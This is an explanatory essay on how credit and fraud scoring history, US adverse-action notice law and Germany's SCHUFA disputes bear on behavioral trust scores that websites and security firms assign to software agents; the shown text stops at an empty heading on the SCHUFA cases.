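# What the history of credit and fraud scoring teaches about behavioral trust scores for software agents

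## How credit scores, fraud scores and agent trust scores work

A credit score is a number that sums up how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders in the United States use credit scores to decide whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. Online shops and card companies use a related tool, the fraud score, to decide whether to let a payment through. Since 2025, several companies have also begun to rate software agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that act on websites or services for someone. An agent might compare flights, fill a shopping basket or pay a bill, and the website has to decide whether to let it. One way to decide is to use a trust score, a number that sums up how far an agent's past behavior justifies letting it act.

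The same few terms describe credit, fraud and agent trust scores. The scored party is the borrower, shopper or agent being scored. The score issuer computes the score. The relying party is the lender, shop, website or agent that uses the score to make a decision. Credit scoring also has furnishers, mostly banks and card companies, which send the issuer records of how their customers have paid. Gating means admitting, limiting, challenging or blocking a party according to a score or classification.

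### The scorecard

Before scoring, credit managers in banks and department stores made lending decisions. The historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that part of their job was to guess at an applicant's personality, and some turned people away for their race, sex or marital status. Other lenders used a list of requirements and rejected any applicant who failed one, however strong the rest of the application.

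The alternative came from two operations researchers, William Fair and Earl Isaac, who founded a consulting firm in California in 1956. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the firm's scorecard, reports that Fair and Isaac wrote to fifty large lenders offering to compute the odds that an applicant would repay. Only a St. Louis subsidiary of the American Investment Company answered. By 1958 Fair, Isaac had installed its first "odds quoters", one for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana, whose borrowers it treated as a separate population. By 1969 seven regional versions covered the lender's roughly 800 offices.

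The product was a table of points on stiff cardboard. Clerks in small-town offices had no calculating machines. They could add reliably but not multiply, and ten to twelve questions were about as many as they could handle. A sample card from the firm's 1977 newsletter, which Poon reproduces, has eight. Here are two invented applicants, with the points from that card:

| Characteristic | Applicant A | Points | Applicant B | Points |
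|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years on job | 5 | 38 | 5 | 38 |
| Finance company loans | None | 22 | One | 0 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | One | 15 |
| Years at address | 2 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Bank account | Checking and savings | 34 | None | 10 |
| Income | $700–1,199 | 47 | $700–1,199 | 47 |
| Worst credit bureau rating | Nothing bad | 16 | Two bad marks | −40 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | One | 10 | One | 10 |
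| Total | | 212 | | 110 |

The card was probably a composite for teaching, though its point values were typical of real cards. Some values look odd, such as 35 points for less than a year in a job but only 30 for one to four and a half years. The points were derived from past accounts, so they could be counterintuitive.

Fair, Isaac's analysts drove around to loan offices and photographed the files of closed accounts. Each file had to show the application and the outcome some time later. The analysts then looked for answers on the applications that separated good accounts from bad ones. The definition of a bad account depended on the lender. At one firm it was one missed payment, and at another it was three months without paying. Developers still choose the definition when they build a score. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings,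 2025) classified a loan as bad if the borrower fell 60 days behind in the first 18 months or the lender wrote it off. A good loan was at least 18 months old and had never been more than 30 days late.

The lender's files recorded outcomes only for people who had received loans, so nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have paid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every kind of score discussed here.

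Hundreds of facts may predict repayment on their own, but a finished scorecard usually uses only 8 to 12, according to *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (2004) by Fishelson-Holstine, then Fair Isaac's vice president for research. Many of the others repeat the same information. Young borrowers, for example, tend to have short job histories and no house, so a loan officer who marks them down separately for age, job history and not owning a house is counting the same information several times. The scorecard's statistical weights correct for this overlap.

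The lender chooses the cutoff. It might accept everyone whose score corresponds to odds of at least 20 to 1 and refuse the rest. Under US credit law, refusing an applicant or worsening the terms is an adverse action, and the lender must notify the applicant, often with reason codes (short standard statements of the factors that lowered the score).

### From score to odds

Odds here means good accounts per bad account. At 20 to 1 a lender expects one borrower in 21 to default, or 4.8%.

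Suppose an applicant starts at odds of 5 to 1, a checking account doubles the odds, and a long stay at one address raises them by half. If the two facts carry separate information, the combined odds are 5 × 2 × 1.5, or 15 to 1. That is a multiplication, the operation that clerks found hard. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A card that lists logarithms, stretched and rounded to whole numbers, lets a clerk reach the same answer by adding. The usual formula is:

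score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The factor sets how many points the score moves when the odds change, and the offset shifts the whole scale up or down. Designers normally start by choosing how many points should double the odds. According to the documentation of Toad, a software library for building scorecards, that number equals factor × ln 2, because doubling the odds adds ln 2 (about 0.693) to their logarithm. If 20 points double the odds, the factor is 20/ln 2, or about 28.9.

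If the designer also wants a score of 600 to mean odds of 20 to 1, the offset is 600 − (20/ln 2) × ln 20, or about 513.6. A score of 580 then means odds of 10 to 1 and an expected default rate of 9.1%. A score of 620 means 40 to 1 and 2.4%, and 640 means 80 to 1 and 1.2%.

Real scales follow the same pattern with other numbers. In the loans that Sinay and colleagues studied, borrowers with a bureau score near 650 repaid at odds of about 4.7 to 1, and the odds doubled with every 30 points or so. A new score on that scale should therefore show odds of about 9.4 to 1 at 680. When the researchers converted a machine-learning model's output to the scale with a straight line, the traditional method, loans scored near 650 had odds of 6.6 to 1 instead of 4.7. A cubic curve brought the odds to 4.3 to 1, much closer to the target.

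The odds of default at a given score also differ between lenders, between one lender's products, and over time, as Fishelson-Holstine acknowledges. The ranking should still hold, so people with higher scores should default less often than people with lower ones. To find out how much less often, a lender has to check the scores against its own accounts.

### One score for every lender

According to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), a custom scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop and suited only the lender whose files were used to build it. The same applicant could be rated a good risk by one lender's scorecard and a poor risk by another's, because each scorecard was based on different past customers.

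Credit bureaus collect payment records from many lenders and sell reports on individuals. In the late 1970s Fair, Isaac began to build scorecards from these reports alone. Its PreScore product let a bank score people who had not applied for anything and mail credit card offers to those above a cutoff. The bureaus kept their records in different ways, so one scorecard would not work for all of them. The firm eventually made a general version for each bureau and programmed it into the bureau's systems. Lenders could then pay to use a scorecard without commissioning one.

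Management Decision Systems, a competitor of Fair, Isaac, released the first mass-market bureau score in 1987, designed mainly to predict bankruptcy. Fair, Isaac followed in 1989 with a general score for all types of credit risk, soon known as the FICO score, and by 1991 it had a version at each of the three national bureaus. The three versions used different data, but the firm scaled them so that a given number stood for the same risk at every bureau. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy much of America's mortgage debt, recommended the scores for mortgage lending. Fair Isaac estimated in 2004 that more than three quarters of new US mortgages involved a FICO score.

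Banks send payment records to a credit bureau, which keeps a file on each person and runs a scoring model owned by a separate company. A lender that may never have met the applicant buys the score. People usually have this arrangement in mind when they talk about a credit bureau for something other than lending. Someone with few or no past loans has a "thin file", which is too short to support a reliable score.

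Poon argues that the common scale changed how people thought about risk. A custom scorecard based risk on how one lender's past customers had paid. Once every lender saw a similar number for the same person, risk began to look like a property of that person. Fair Isaac did not advertise the scores on national television until 2003, almost fifteen years after lenders had started buying them.

### What scoring gained one car lender

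Fair Isaac, which sells credit scoring, says a lender that moves from human judgment to scoring can cut losses by 20 to 30% while accepting as many people, or accept 20 to 30% more people at the same level of loss. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) provides an outside estimate, using the transaction records of a large company that sold used cars on credit to people with poor credit histories. The company's average applicant had a household income of about $28,000. Interest rates were close to 30% a year, and borrowers fully repaid fewer than four in ten loans.

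Until mid-2001, the company did not look at credit bureau histories. Dealership staff assessed applicants themselves, and everyone had to put down at least $600. Then the company began to buy bureau data and compute its own score. The minimum down payment stayed at around $600 for low-risk applicants but rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest. Applicants with better scores could also choose newer and more expensive cars.

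Comparing loans made in 2000 with those made from July 2001 to June 2002, the economists found that profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on an average principal of about $9,000. It rose for different reasons at the two ends of the range:

- Before scoring, almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car. That share fell by more than half. Among those who still bought, the default rate dropped from 70% to 62%, and profit per sale rose by about $1,200.
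- Low-risk applicants bought about as often as before, and their default rate changed little. They took larger loans for better cars. The average price went up by $1,125 and the company's cost for the car by only $431, and profit per sale rose by about $1,060.

I.e. the lender gained about as much from lending more to good risks as from keeping bad ones out.

The comparison has no control group, and 12% fewer people applied in the second period. But the economy was weaker by then, and adjusting for local unemployment and house prices increased the estimated gain. I think a more important limit is that the estimate covers only the lender's profits. We can't tell from the records how many of the people kept out by the higher down payment would have repaid.

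*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) concluded that scoring narrowed the gap in profits between weaker and stronger dealerships. The 2009 draft had found little sign of this.

### Fraud scores

A fraud score concerns a single event. When a shopper presses the pay button, the shop or card company sends details of the order to a scoring system, which returns a number in a fraction of a second. That number estimates how likely the payment is to be genuine. The credit score covers a different risk, that the cardholder won't pay the bill next month. A thief using a stolen card should therefore get a bad fraud score even if the cardholder has excellent credit.

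Fraud scores also use different evidence from credit scores. It can include the device and browser, the network address, the distance between the billing and delivery addresses, and the number of cards tried on the same device in the past hour. Some systems also look at how the person types and moves around the page. The shopper supplies most of this without noticing. The system doesn't know for certain who the shopper is, so it links the visit to earlier ones through shared details such as a device, card or email address.

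Developers train these models on payments that later proved fraudulent. The sign of fraud is often a chargeback, where the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it, sometimes weeks later. A payment that the shop blocked never produces a chargeback, so selective labels are also a problem for fraud scores.

Fraud scores can be calculated the same way as credit scores, but on many fraud scales a higher number means higher risk. Shops often set more than one threshold. They accept the safest orders, refuse the riskiest, and require a one-time code or a human review for those in between.

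### Agent trust scores

Agent ratings grew partly out of this fraud business. HUMAN Security, which protects websites against bots and fraud, sells its agent ratings as a module of an existing anti-fraud product. For years such companies mainly tried to tell people from programs and block the programs. That works badly once customers send programs to shop for them, and HUMAN Security warns its clients that blocking all unknown automation may mean blocking customers.

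An agent's visit involves three parties: the agent, its operator and its user. Only the agent gets the score. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and can change or replace it. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator and user may be the same, but a shopper who uses a large company's assistant has very little control over how it behaves.

HUMAN Security sorts agents into high, medium and low trust using signals of identity, behavior and verification. According to its *About Agent Trust Levels*, a provider can raise its agent's level by proving the agent's identity cryptographically, keeping its identity signals consistent and obeying robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. A reasonable number of purchases relative to requests also counts in the agent's favor. Hidden identity, past abuse and a lack of market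 adoption lower the level, though a lack of adoption is more like a thin credit file than misconduct.

Other web-security firms take a similar approach. In early 2025, DataDome began building a product that identifies, classifies and scores agents in real time. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, places behaviors on a spectrum from trusted to malicious. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* defines a "Verified" bot or agent as one that identifies itself honestly and does not abuse the trust it has earned.

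An agent's identity is harder to pin down than a borrower's. A borrower is one person for life, while "the agent" may be a product with a million users, one running copy of it, a cryptographic key or a payment wallet. Names are also easy to fake. HUMAN Security, a vendor reporting on its own data, found that 5.7% of the traffic presenting itself as an AI crawler or scraper was something else. Some defenders therefore look for a behavioral fingerprint, a pattern in typing, scrolling, timing or tool use that identifies a kind of agent or the model behind it. An operator with a bad record can also drop its old identity and start again under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Or it can create many identities that it secretly controls, known as Sybil identities, and have them praise each other.

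Some issuers are not security companies. RNWY (2026) scores agents and the wallets behind them from public blockchain records, and publishes its calculations. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a score with five dimensions, based partly on past behavior, that would determine how much an agent may spend. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that writes internet standards. Another Internet-Draft, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), would attach a trust score to an agent's identity.

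A score can also come from tests instead of a live record. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project under India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, runs agents through simulated tasks, some with attacks built in. It grades ten aspects of each run from 0 to 100, including whether the agent kept to its instructions, called the right tools and resisted attack. The total is a weighted average, but it cannot exceed 30 if the grade for security, for faithfulness to what the tools returned or for consistent execution falls below 30. For example, security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with 20 for security and 100 on everything else averages 93.6, but its published score is 30.

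AgentAudit's scoring looks like a credit scorecard, but its weights are the designers' own defaults, which Nag and colleagues say still need calibrating against evidence. Fair, Isaac based its points on what borrowers had later done. Calibrating agent scores is difficult partly because they have no agreed equivalent of default, the fairly clear event that credit scores predict. A shop may care about stolen accounts, a publisher about copied articles, and a payment firm about purchases the user never wanted.

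A relying party can do more than allow or block an agent. HUMAN's list of options includes slowing the agent down, asking it for verification, restricting what it may do and deliberately misdirecting it. For example, a site might let an unfamiliar agent read prices but not log in.

The table below compares the three kinds of score. The last column describes typical cases, since agent scoring has no standard form yet.

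| | Credit score | Fraud score | Agent trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A named person with a long-lived file | A card, device or account that may be in the wrong hands | A product, running copy, key or wallet that the operator can change or replace |
| Evidence | Payment records from many lenders | Device, network, order details and behavior on the page | Declared identity, cryptographic proof, behavior on sites, past abuse, sometimes test results |
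| Outcome predicted | Serious late payment or default over months or years | Fraud in this transaction | No agreed outcome; abuse, rule-breaking or unsafe action |
| Speed | Quick to compute, from records built up over years | A fraction of a second | Often real time for gating; the underlying level may change slowly |
| Who is harmed by an error | A sound borrower who is refused or pays more; a lender who takes on a bad loan | An honest shopper and the shop that loses the sale; whoever bears the cost of a missed fraud | The user whose task fails, the operator, and the site that loses a customer or admits an abusive agent |

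## The adverse-action notice in American credit law

Two federal laws set out what an American lender must tell an applicant it refuses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) helps people find and correct the credit file behind a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which Congress extended in 1976, bans discrimination in lending and gives applicants the right to know the lender's reasons. Lenders usually satisfy both laws with a single letter, the adverse-action notice.

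### Files that applicants could not see

By the late 1960s American credit bureaus held files on more than 110 million people, and in 1967 they issued over 97 million reports. The files typically covered debts, payment history and public records. According to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971), a note in the Duke Law Journal, some reports also included what neighbors and co-workers thought of a person's habits and morals.

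The largest of these firms, the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, had 45 million files. *U.S. moves to curb prying*, a newspaper report from 1971, describes how one of its agents advised an insurer not to cover two women who needed a policy for a business deal. The agent's report alleged "lesbian activities", based on the word of neighbors, none of whom claimed to have seen anything. The insurer refused the policy, and the women had no chance to find out why.

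Bureaus could also be careless about who received a report. In March 1969, CBS News reported on air that it had set up a fake company with a rented mailbox, picked names at random from telephone books and written to twenty bureaus saying it wanted to give these people credit. Ten mailed back reports without asking any questions. CBS cut between this story and an interview in which the head of the bureaus' trade association said that only legitimate lenders could obtain reports.

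A Senate committee listed seven problems with the credit reporting industry. People did not know that a bad report had harmed them. Those who did know, and knew which bureau had sent it, often could not see what it said. Those who did see it had trouble correcting it. The committee also objected to weak confidentiality, intrusive personal details, out-of-date public records, and bad marks that could stay on file permanently after a person's record had improved.

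The FCRA addressed the first three problems in order. A company that refused someone because of a credit report had to name the bureau that supplied it. The bureau had to disclose the "nature and substance" of everything in the file except medical information, though the applicant had no right to handle the file. If the applicant disputed an item, the bureau had to investigate again, unless it had reasonable grounds to think the complaint frivolous. It had to delete anything that was wrong or could not be verified, so the applicant did not have to prove the item false. An applicant who still disagreed could add a short statement to the file. Most negative items had to be removed after seven years, and bankruptcies after fourteen.

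Congress has since added to the notice. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company that refuses someone partly or wholly because of a credit report must provide:

- notice of the adverse action
- the bureau's name, address and telephone number, with a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it
- any credit score it used, with the range of possible scores, the date, the source and the key factors that lowered the score
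- notice of the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days, and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added the score and its key factors to what the notice must include. The duty to send a notice covers insurers, employers and landlords as well as lenders. A related rule may also require a lender to notify a borrower who gets materially worse terms than many other customers.

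The protection is weaker when the damaging information did not come from a credit bureau. If a lender refuses consumer credit because of information from another outside source, it must disclose only the "nature of the information", and only if the applicant asks in writing within 60 days.

### Credit for women, and the right to reasons

ECOA grew out of complaints by women. Smithsonian magazine's *Voices on Independence* (2024) recounts that in the early 1970s women's organizations gathered thousands of letters about banks and obtained hearings before the new National Commission on Consumer Finance. According to RISMedia's summary, the commission's 1972 report found that single women had more trouble getting credit than single men, that lenders were unwilling to give married women credit in their own names, and that divorced and widowed women struggled to re-establish credit. At a 1973 hearing,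 Congresswoman Martha Griffiths said that lenders often asked single women for cosigners even when their incomes were high enough for the loan.

There was little sign that the women were worse risks. In 1964 Paul Smith had compared the credit accounts of single men and single women. Of the men's 8,795 accounts, 176 (2%) defaulted, compared with 33 of the women's 4,337 (about 0.75%). These figures cover only people whom lenders had accepted, so they can't show that women in general were safer borrowers (the selective labels problem again). But if lenders had held women to a stricter standard, we would expect the women they accepted to default much less often than the men.

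Representative Bella Abzug introduced a bill in the House, where it stalled. Emily Card, a congressional fellow, then persuaded Senator William Brock to take up the cause, and Congress passed ECOA on October 28, 1974. The act banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and gave applicants an express right to learn the reasons for an adverse action.

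Ammermann (2013), in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, explains that the duty to give reasons is meant to protect against discrimination as well as to make lending decisions clearer. If a lender cites "length of residence" for rejecting an applicant but accepted other people who had moved just as recently, the applicant or a regulator can question that reason.

The two laws overlap, but they cover different people and answer different questions:

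| | FCRA | ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a notice | Individuals only | Individuals and businesses |
| What triggers it | A decision based at least partly on a credit report, with narrower duties for some other outside information | Refusal of credit or worse terms on an account, whatever the evidence |
| What the applicant learns | Which bureau supplied the report, the score used and its key factors | The lender's specific principal reasons, or how to request them |
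| Deadline for the notice | None specified | Usually 30 days after a complete application |
| Main use to the applicant | Finding and correcting errors in the file | Understanding and questioning the decision |

ECOA gives businesses somewhat weaker rights to an explanation than individuals. A firm with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days. ECOA's rules also generally don't count a refusal to authorize a purchase at the point of sale as adverse action, so a declined card payment does not usually require a notice of reasons.

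Neither law obliges a lender to reconsider once a bureau has corrected the file. The applicant may have to apply again.

### What counts as a reason

The statute, in the U.S. Code (2020), accepts a statement of reasons only if it contains the specific reasons for the action. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now maintains Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA. These rules go further than the statute. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender may not simply tell applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or cite its "internal standards or policies".

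The 1977 scorecard shows why. Suppose the lender's cutoff was 150 points and Applicant B scored 110. A notice saying only that B fell short of the cutoff would be equally true of every applicant rejected for a low score. B could not tell whether the problem was the finance company loan, the missing bank account or the two bad marks at the credit bureau. If the bureau had mixed up B's file with someone else's, B would have no particular reason to check it unless the notice named the credit bureau rating.

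The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official comment on the regulation, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the real factor even when its connection with repayment is unclear, as in the comment's example, "age of automobile".

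Many lenders combine a score with fixed rules or human judgment, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but a loan officer refuses the loan, the lender must disclose what the officer considered. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's judgment. A lender that automatically refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

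Lenders can use the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002 — Sample Notification Forms*. One is a checklist of 23 reasons, from "temporary residence" to "garnishment or attachment", with a line for anything else. But a lender can't just tick the closest reason. If it considers only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

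A reason may still be very short. The comment allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence", because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Such a short reason can mislead. Someone with three years in a job who reads "length of employment" would naturally assume that three years was too short, but on the 1977 scorecard a person who had started last month would have scored higher.

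The notice may also contain two lists that look alike. Suppose a bank buys a credit score and then refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low. The FCRA part of the letter lists the key factors that lowered the credit score, such as high card balances and recent inquiries. The ECOA part must give the bank's own reason, which is income. Under the comment, the key factors cannot substitute for the reasons. An applicant who acts only on the key factors could pay down the cards, reapply and be refused again.

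### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard has to decide which factors count as the principal reasons. The official comment describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant with other people on each factor. The comparison is needed because some factors carry fewer points for everybody, so the factors on which an applicant earned the fewest points aren't necessarily the principal reasons.

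One method compares the refused applicant with applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the cutoff. The lender averages those applicants' points on each factor and finds the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below the average. The other method uses the average for all applicants instead.

Here is an invented example. The cutoff is 200, and the applicant has 165 points.

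| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Debt use | 55 | 60 | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| Length of history | 30 | 55 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Inquiries | 60 | 40 | None | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 165 | 205 | | 230 | |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest shortfall is in payment history, at 30 points below the average. Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is in debt use, at 25 points below the average. The two comparisons give different results because people who just passed average only 60 points on debt use, while all applicants average 80.

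A notice with only two reasons could therefore differ considerably depending on the comparison group. If the lender compares the applicant with those who just passed, it would name payment history and length of history and omit debt use. It would name debt use first if it used all applicants instead, followed by either payment history or length of history, which tie. Both notices would be lawful. The comment also permits any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one.

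The difference matters to the applicant because card balances can fall within months if there is money to pay them, while a longer credit history takes years. But neither notice tells the applicant what would be enough for approval. This applicant is 35 points short. Raising the points for payment history to the average of those who just passed would bring the total to 195, and raising the points for debt use to the average of all applicants would bring it to 190. Both totals are still too low, and the applicant would not know this because Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose the points for each factor or the averages.

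Comparing a refused applicant with people who just passed seems more useful to someone deciding what to change, because it shows what separates a refusal from a narrow acceptance. Comparing the applicant with all applicants is closer to the wording of the CFPB's sample letter for credit scoring, which lists the reasons an applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

### Errors in credit reports, and how well disputes work

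Giving people reasons and access to their files helps more if they can find mistakes and get them corrected. Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission, the general consumer protection agency, to study how accurate credit reports were. The FTC completed a study in 2012 and reported its main findings to Congress in 2013. The FTC describes the study as the first major one to look at all the main groups involved in credit reporting and scoring, including consumers, furnishers and Fair Isaac.

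The study covered 1,001 randomly selected people and examined nearly 3,000 of their credit reports from the three national bureaus. A trained associate went through the reports with each person. Those who found an error that might affect their score disputed it with the bureau, and the researchers then compared their scores before and after any correction.

About 26% of the participants found at least one potentially important error. About 21% filed a dispute that led a bureau to change at least one report, and 13% saw their score change as a result. For about 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk category, where they might pay less for a loan.

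Errors were common, but most did not affect what a person would pay. The 5% figure is the most relevant for lending decisions, but it is an average over everyone with a credit file, including people with excellent scores who had little to gain from a correction. The share could well be higher among people whom a lender has just refused because of a report, though the study did not sample them separately.

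How well disputes work is harder to judge. About four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to their report, but they had help from a trained associate, which ordinary applicants don't get. A change also doesn't prove that the original report was wrong, since a bureau must delete any item it can't verify. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was inaccurate.

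One likely reason is that the bureau typically passes the dispute to the furnisher that supplied the item, and the furnisher checks its own records. If a bank has attached a missed payment to the wrong customer, its records may confirm the mistake.

There is much less evidence on whether the notice itself helps. A good test would compare refused applicants who received reasons with similar applicants who did not, which is difficult because the law entitles nearly all of them to reasons. The FTC study suggests that checking a credit file is worthwhile for some people, but it does not show how many refused applicants read the letter, order the report and dispute an error.

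The notices themselves can also be faulty. Ammermann, then an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reported that violations often involved reasons that were inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing. Some lenders also left out the credit score because they wrongly thought they had to disclose it only when it was the sole or main reason for the decision. Applicants would have trouble spotting either mistake, because they would need the very information that the lender left out or got wrong.

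### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Both of the comment's methods work well when each factor has its own points, but many machine-learning models do not score applicants that way. Suppose a model takes off 40 points only when an applicant has both heavy debt use and a short credit history. If either one changes, the applicant gets all 40 points back. Counting this way attributes 40 points to each factor, or 80 in total, although the applicant lost only 40.

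Developers often divide such a loss using the Shapley value, which averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If debt use is added first, it doesn't lower the score, and the short history then lowers it by 40 points. In the other order, debt use lowers it by 40. Each factor therefore averages 20 points. That division is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of method, as with the two averages above. It also doesn't show that fixing either problem alone would restore all 40 points.

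In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a statement of how it read the law, telling lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned them not to rely on the sample checklist when the real reason was different or more specific. For example, it said that a lender that cut a customer's credit because of where the person shopped or what they bought would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history."

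The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The others included a 2022 circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a credit report dispute, and older bulletins on furnishers' duty to investigate.

The legal duty to give reasons remains, although the CFPB has withdrawn its detailed explanation of how that duty applies to complex models. The statute still requires specific reasons. The regulation still rules out citing only a score, and its official comment still requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually used. None of these contains an exception for machine learning, so a lender that can't work out why its model refused someone has the same legal problem as before the withdrawal. Lenders may, however, reasonably expect less pressure from the CFPB on this point.

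### The end of the effects test

In April 2026 the CFPB went further and changed Regulation B. The old version recognized the effects test, or disparate-impact liability, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results even if the lender did not mean to discriminate.

Suppose a scorecard subtracts points for loans from finance companies, and people of one race use those companies more because few banks have branches near their homes. The scorecard does not include race, but it lowers that group's scores on average. Under the effects test, the lender might have had to show that the factor met a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice could be unlawful if another method would have worked about as well with less unequal results.

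The new rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or sex. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule did not change the adverse-action notice.

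The notice is a poor substitute for the effects test because it lists only the factors that counted in one applicant's case. Letters to a Black applicant and a white applicant could both accurately give "loans from finance companies" as a reason. The unequal effect is visible only when somebody compares the scores of many applicants.

The CFPB bases the change mainly on the wording of the statute, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises lenders. The Supreme Court has accepted the effects test under laws on housing and on age discrimination in employment, which contain phrases about results, such as a ban on acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which the CFPB reads as a reference to the lender's intent. The effects test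 was added to Regulation B in 1977 because of the legislative history, but the CFPB holds that this history cannot override the text.

The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress knew about the effects test when it extended ECOA in 1976. Five years earlier the Supreme Court had adopted the test for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and the Senate report on ECOA referred to that case. The group also cites about fifty years of consistent interpretation by regulators and courts, during which Congress amended ECOA several times without removing the test.

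The courts have not settled the matter, and the CFPB's reading does not bind them. According to Husch Blackwell, no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out the effects test under ECOA or clearly confirmed it in a modern decision covering all contexts. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has noted that ECOA lacks the phrase about adverse effects but has declined to say what that omission means. Mortgage lenders still face the effects test under the Fair Housing Act, and several states apply similar tests to lending of all kinds. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states without such a law.

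Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule and will apply unless a court sets it aside. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that written arguments in the case will continue until January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed in Massachusetts on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organizations representing them.

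## The SCHUFA cases and the right to an explanation in Europe

In Europe, a refused applicant's rights come mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people access to the data organizations hold about them, and further rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement. Credit bureaus argued for years that they only supplied a number and did not make decisions.

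The main dispute concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. By its own count, SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Germans regularly have their credit checked when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract.

### The formula as a trade secret

On January 28, 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on how much SCHUFA had to reveal. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014) explains that the claimant's car loan had at first fallen through because of an incorrect SCHUFA report. According to the law firm Hunton, the case raised the questions of whether SCHUFA had to disclose how it weighted each factor and whether it had to disclose how it formed the groups it compared people with.

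The court dismissed her claim. It held that credit bureaus must disclose the personal data they hold on someone, but not how they turn that data into a score. According to Blasek (2025), the ruling protected as secret the formula, the general statistical values in it, the weights and the make-up of the comparison groups. The court reasoned that competitors could copy the method if its details became known.

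Under the ruling, Applicant B from the 1977 scorecard could have found out that the file held a finance company loan and two bad marks, and could have disputed any of them. But B could not have learned that the bad marks lowered the score by 56 points and the loan by only 22, or how many points a change would bring.

SCHUFA also argued, as issuers of fraud scores do, that publishing the formula would help people manipulate their scores. The worry about competitors is a weaker reason for refusing to explain one person's score, since a single explanation reveals little of the formula, though thousands together might reveal much more.

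People who asked for their data did not necessarily see the score that a lender used. In Blasek's example, the free report showed a "base score" of 99.62%, while a paid report listed separate scores for different industries, such as 9955 for banks and 9988 for mail-order firms. BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, confirms that SCHUFA did not show the base score to businesses.

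### When producing a score is a decision

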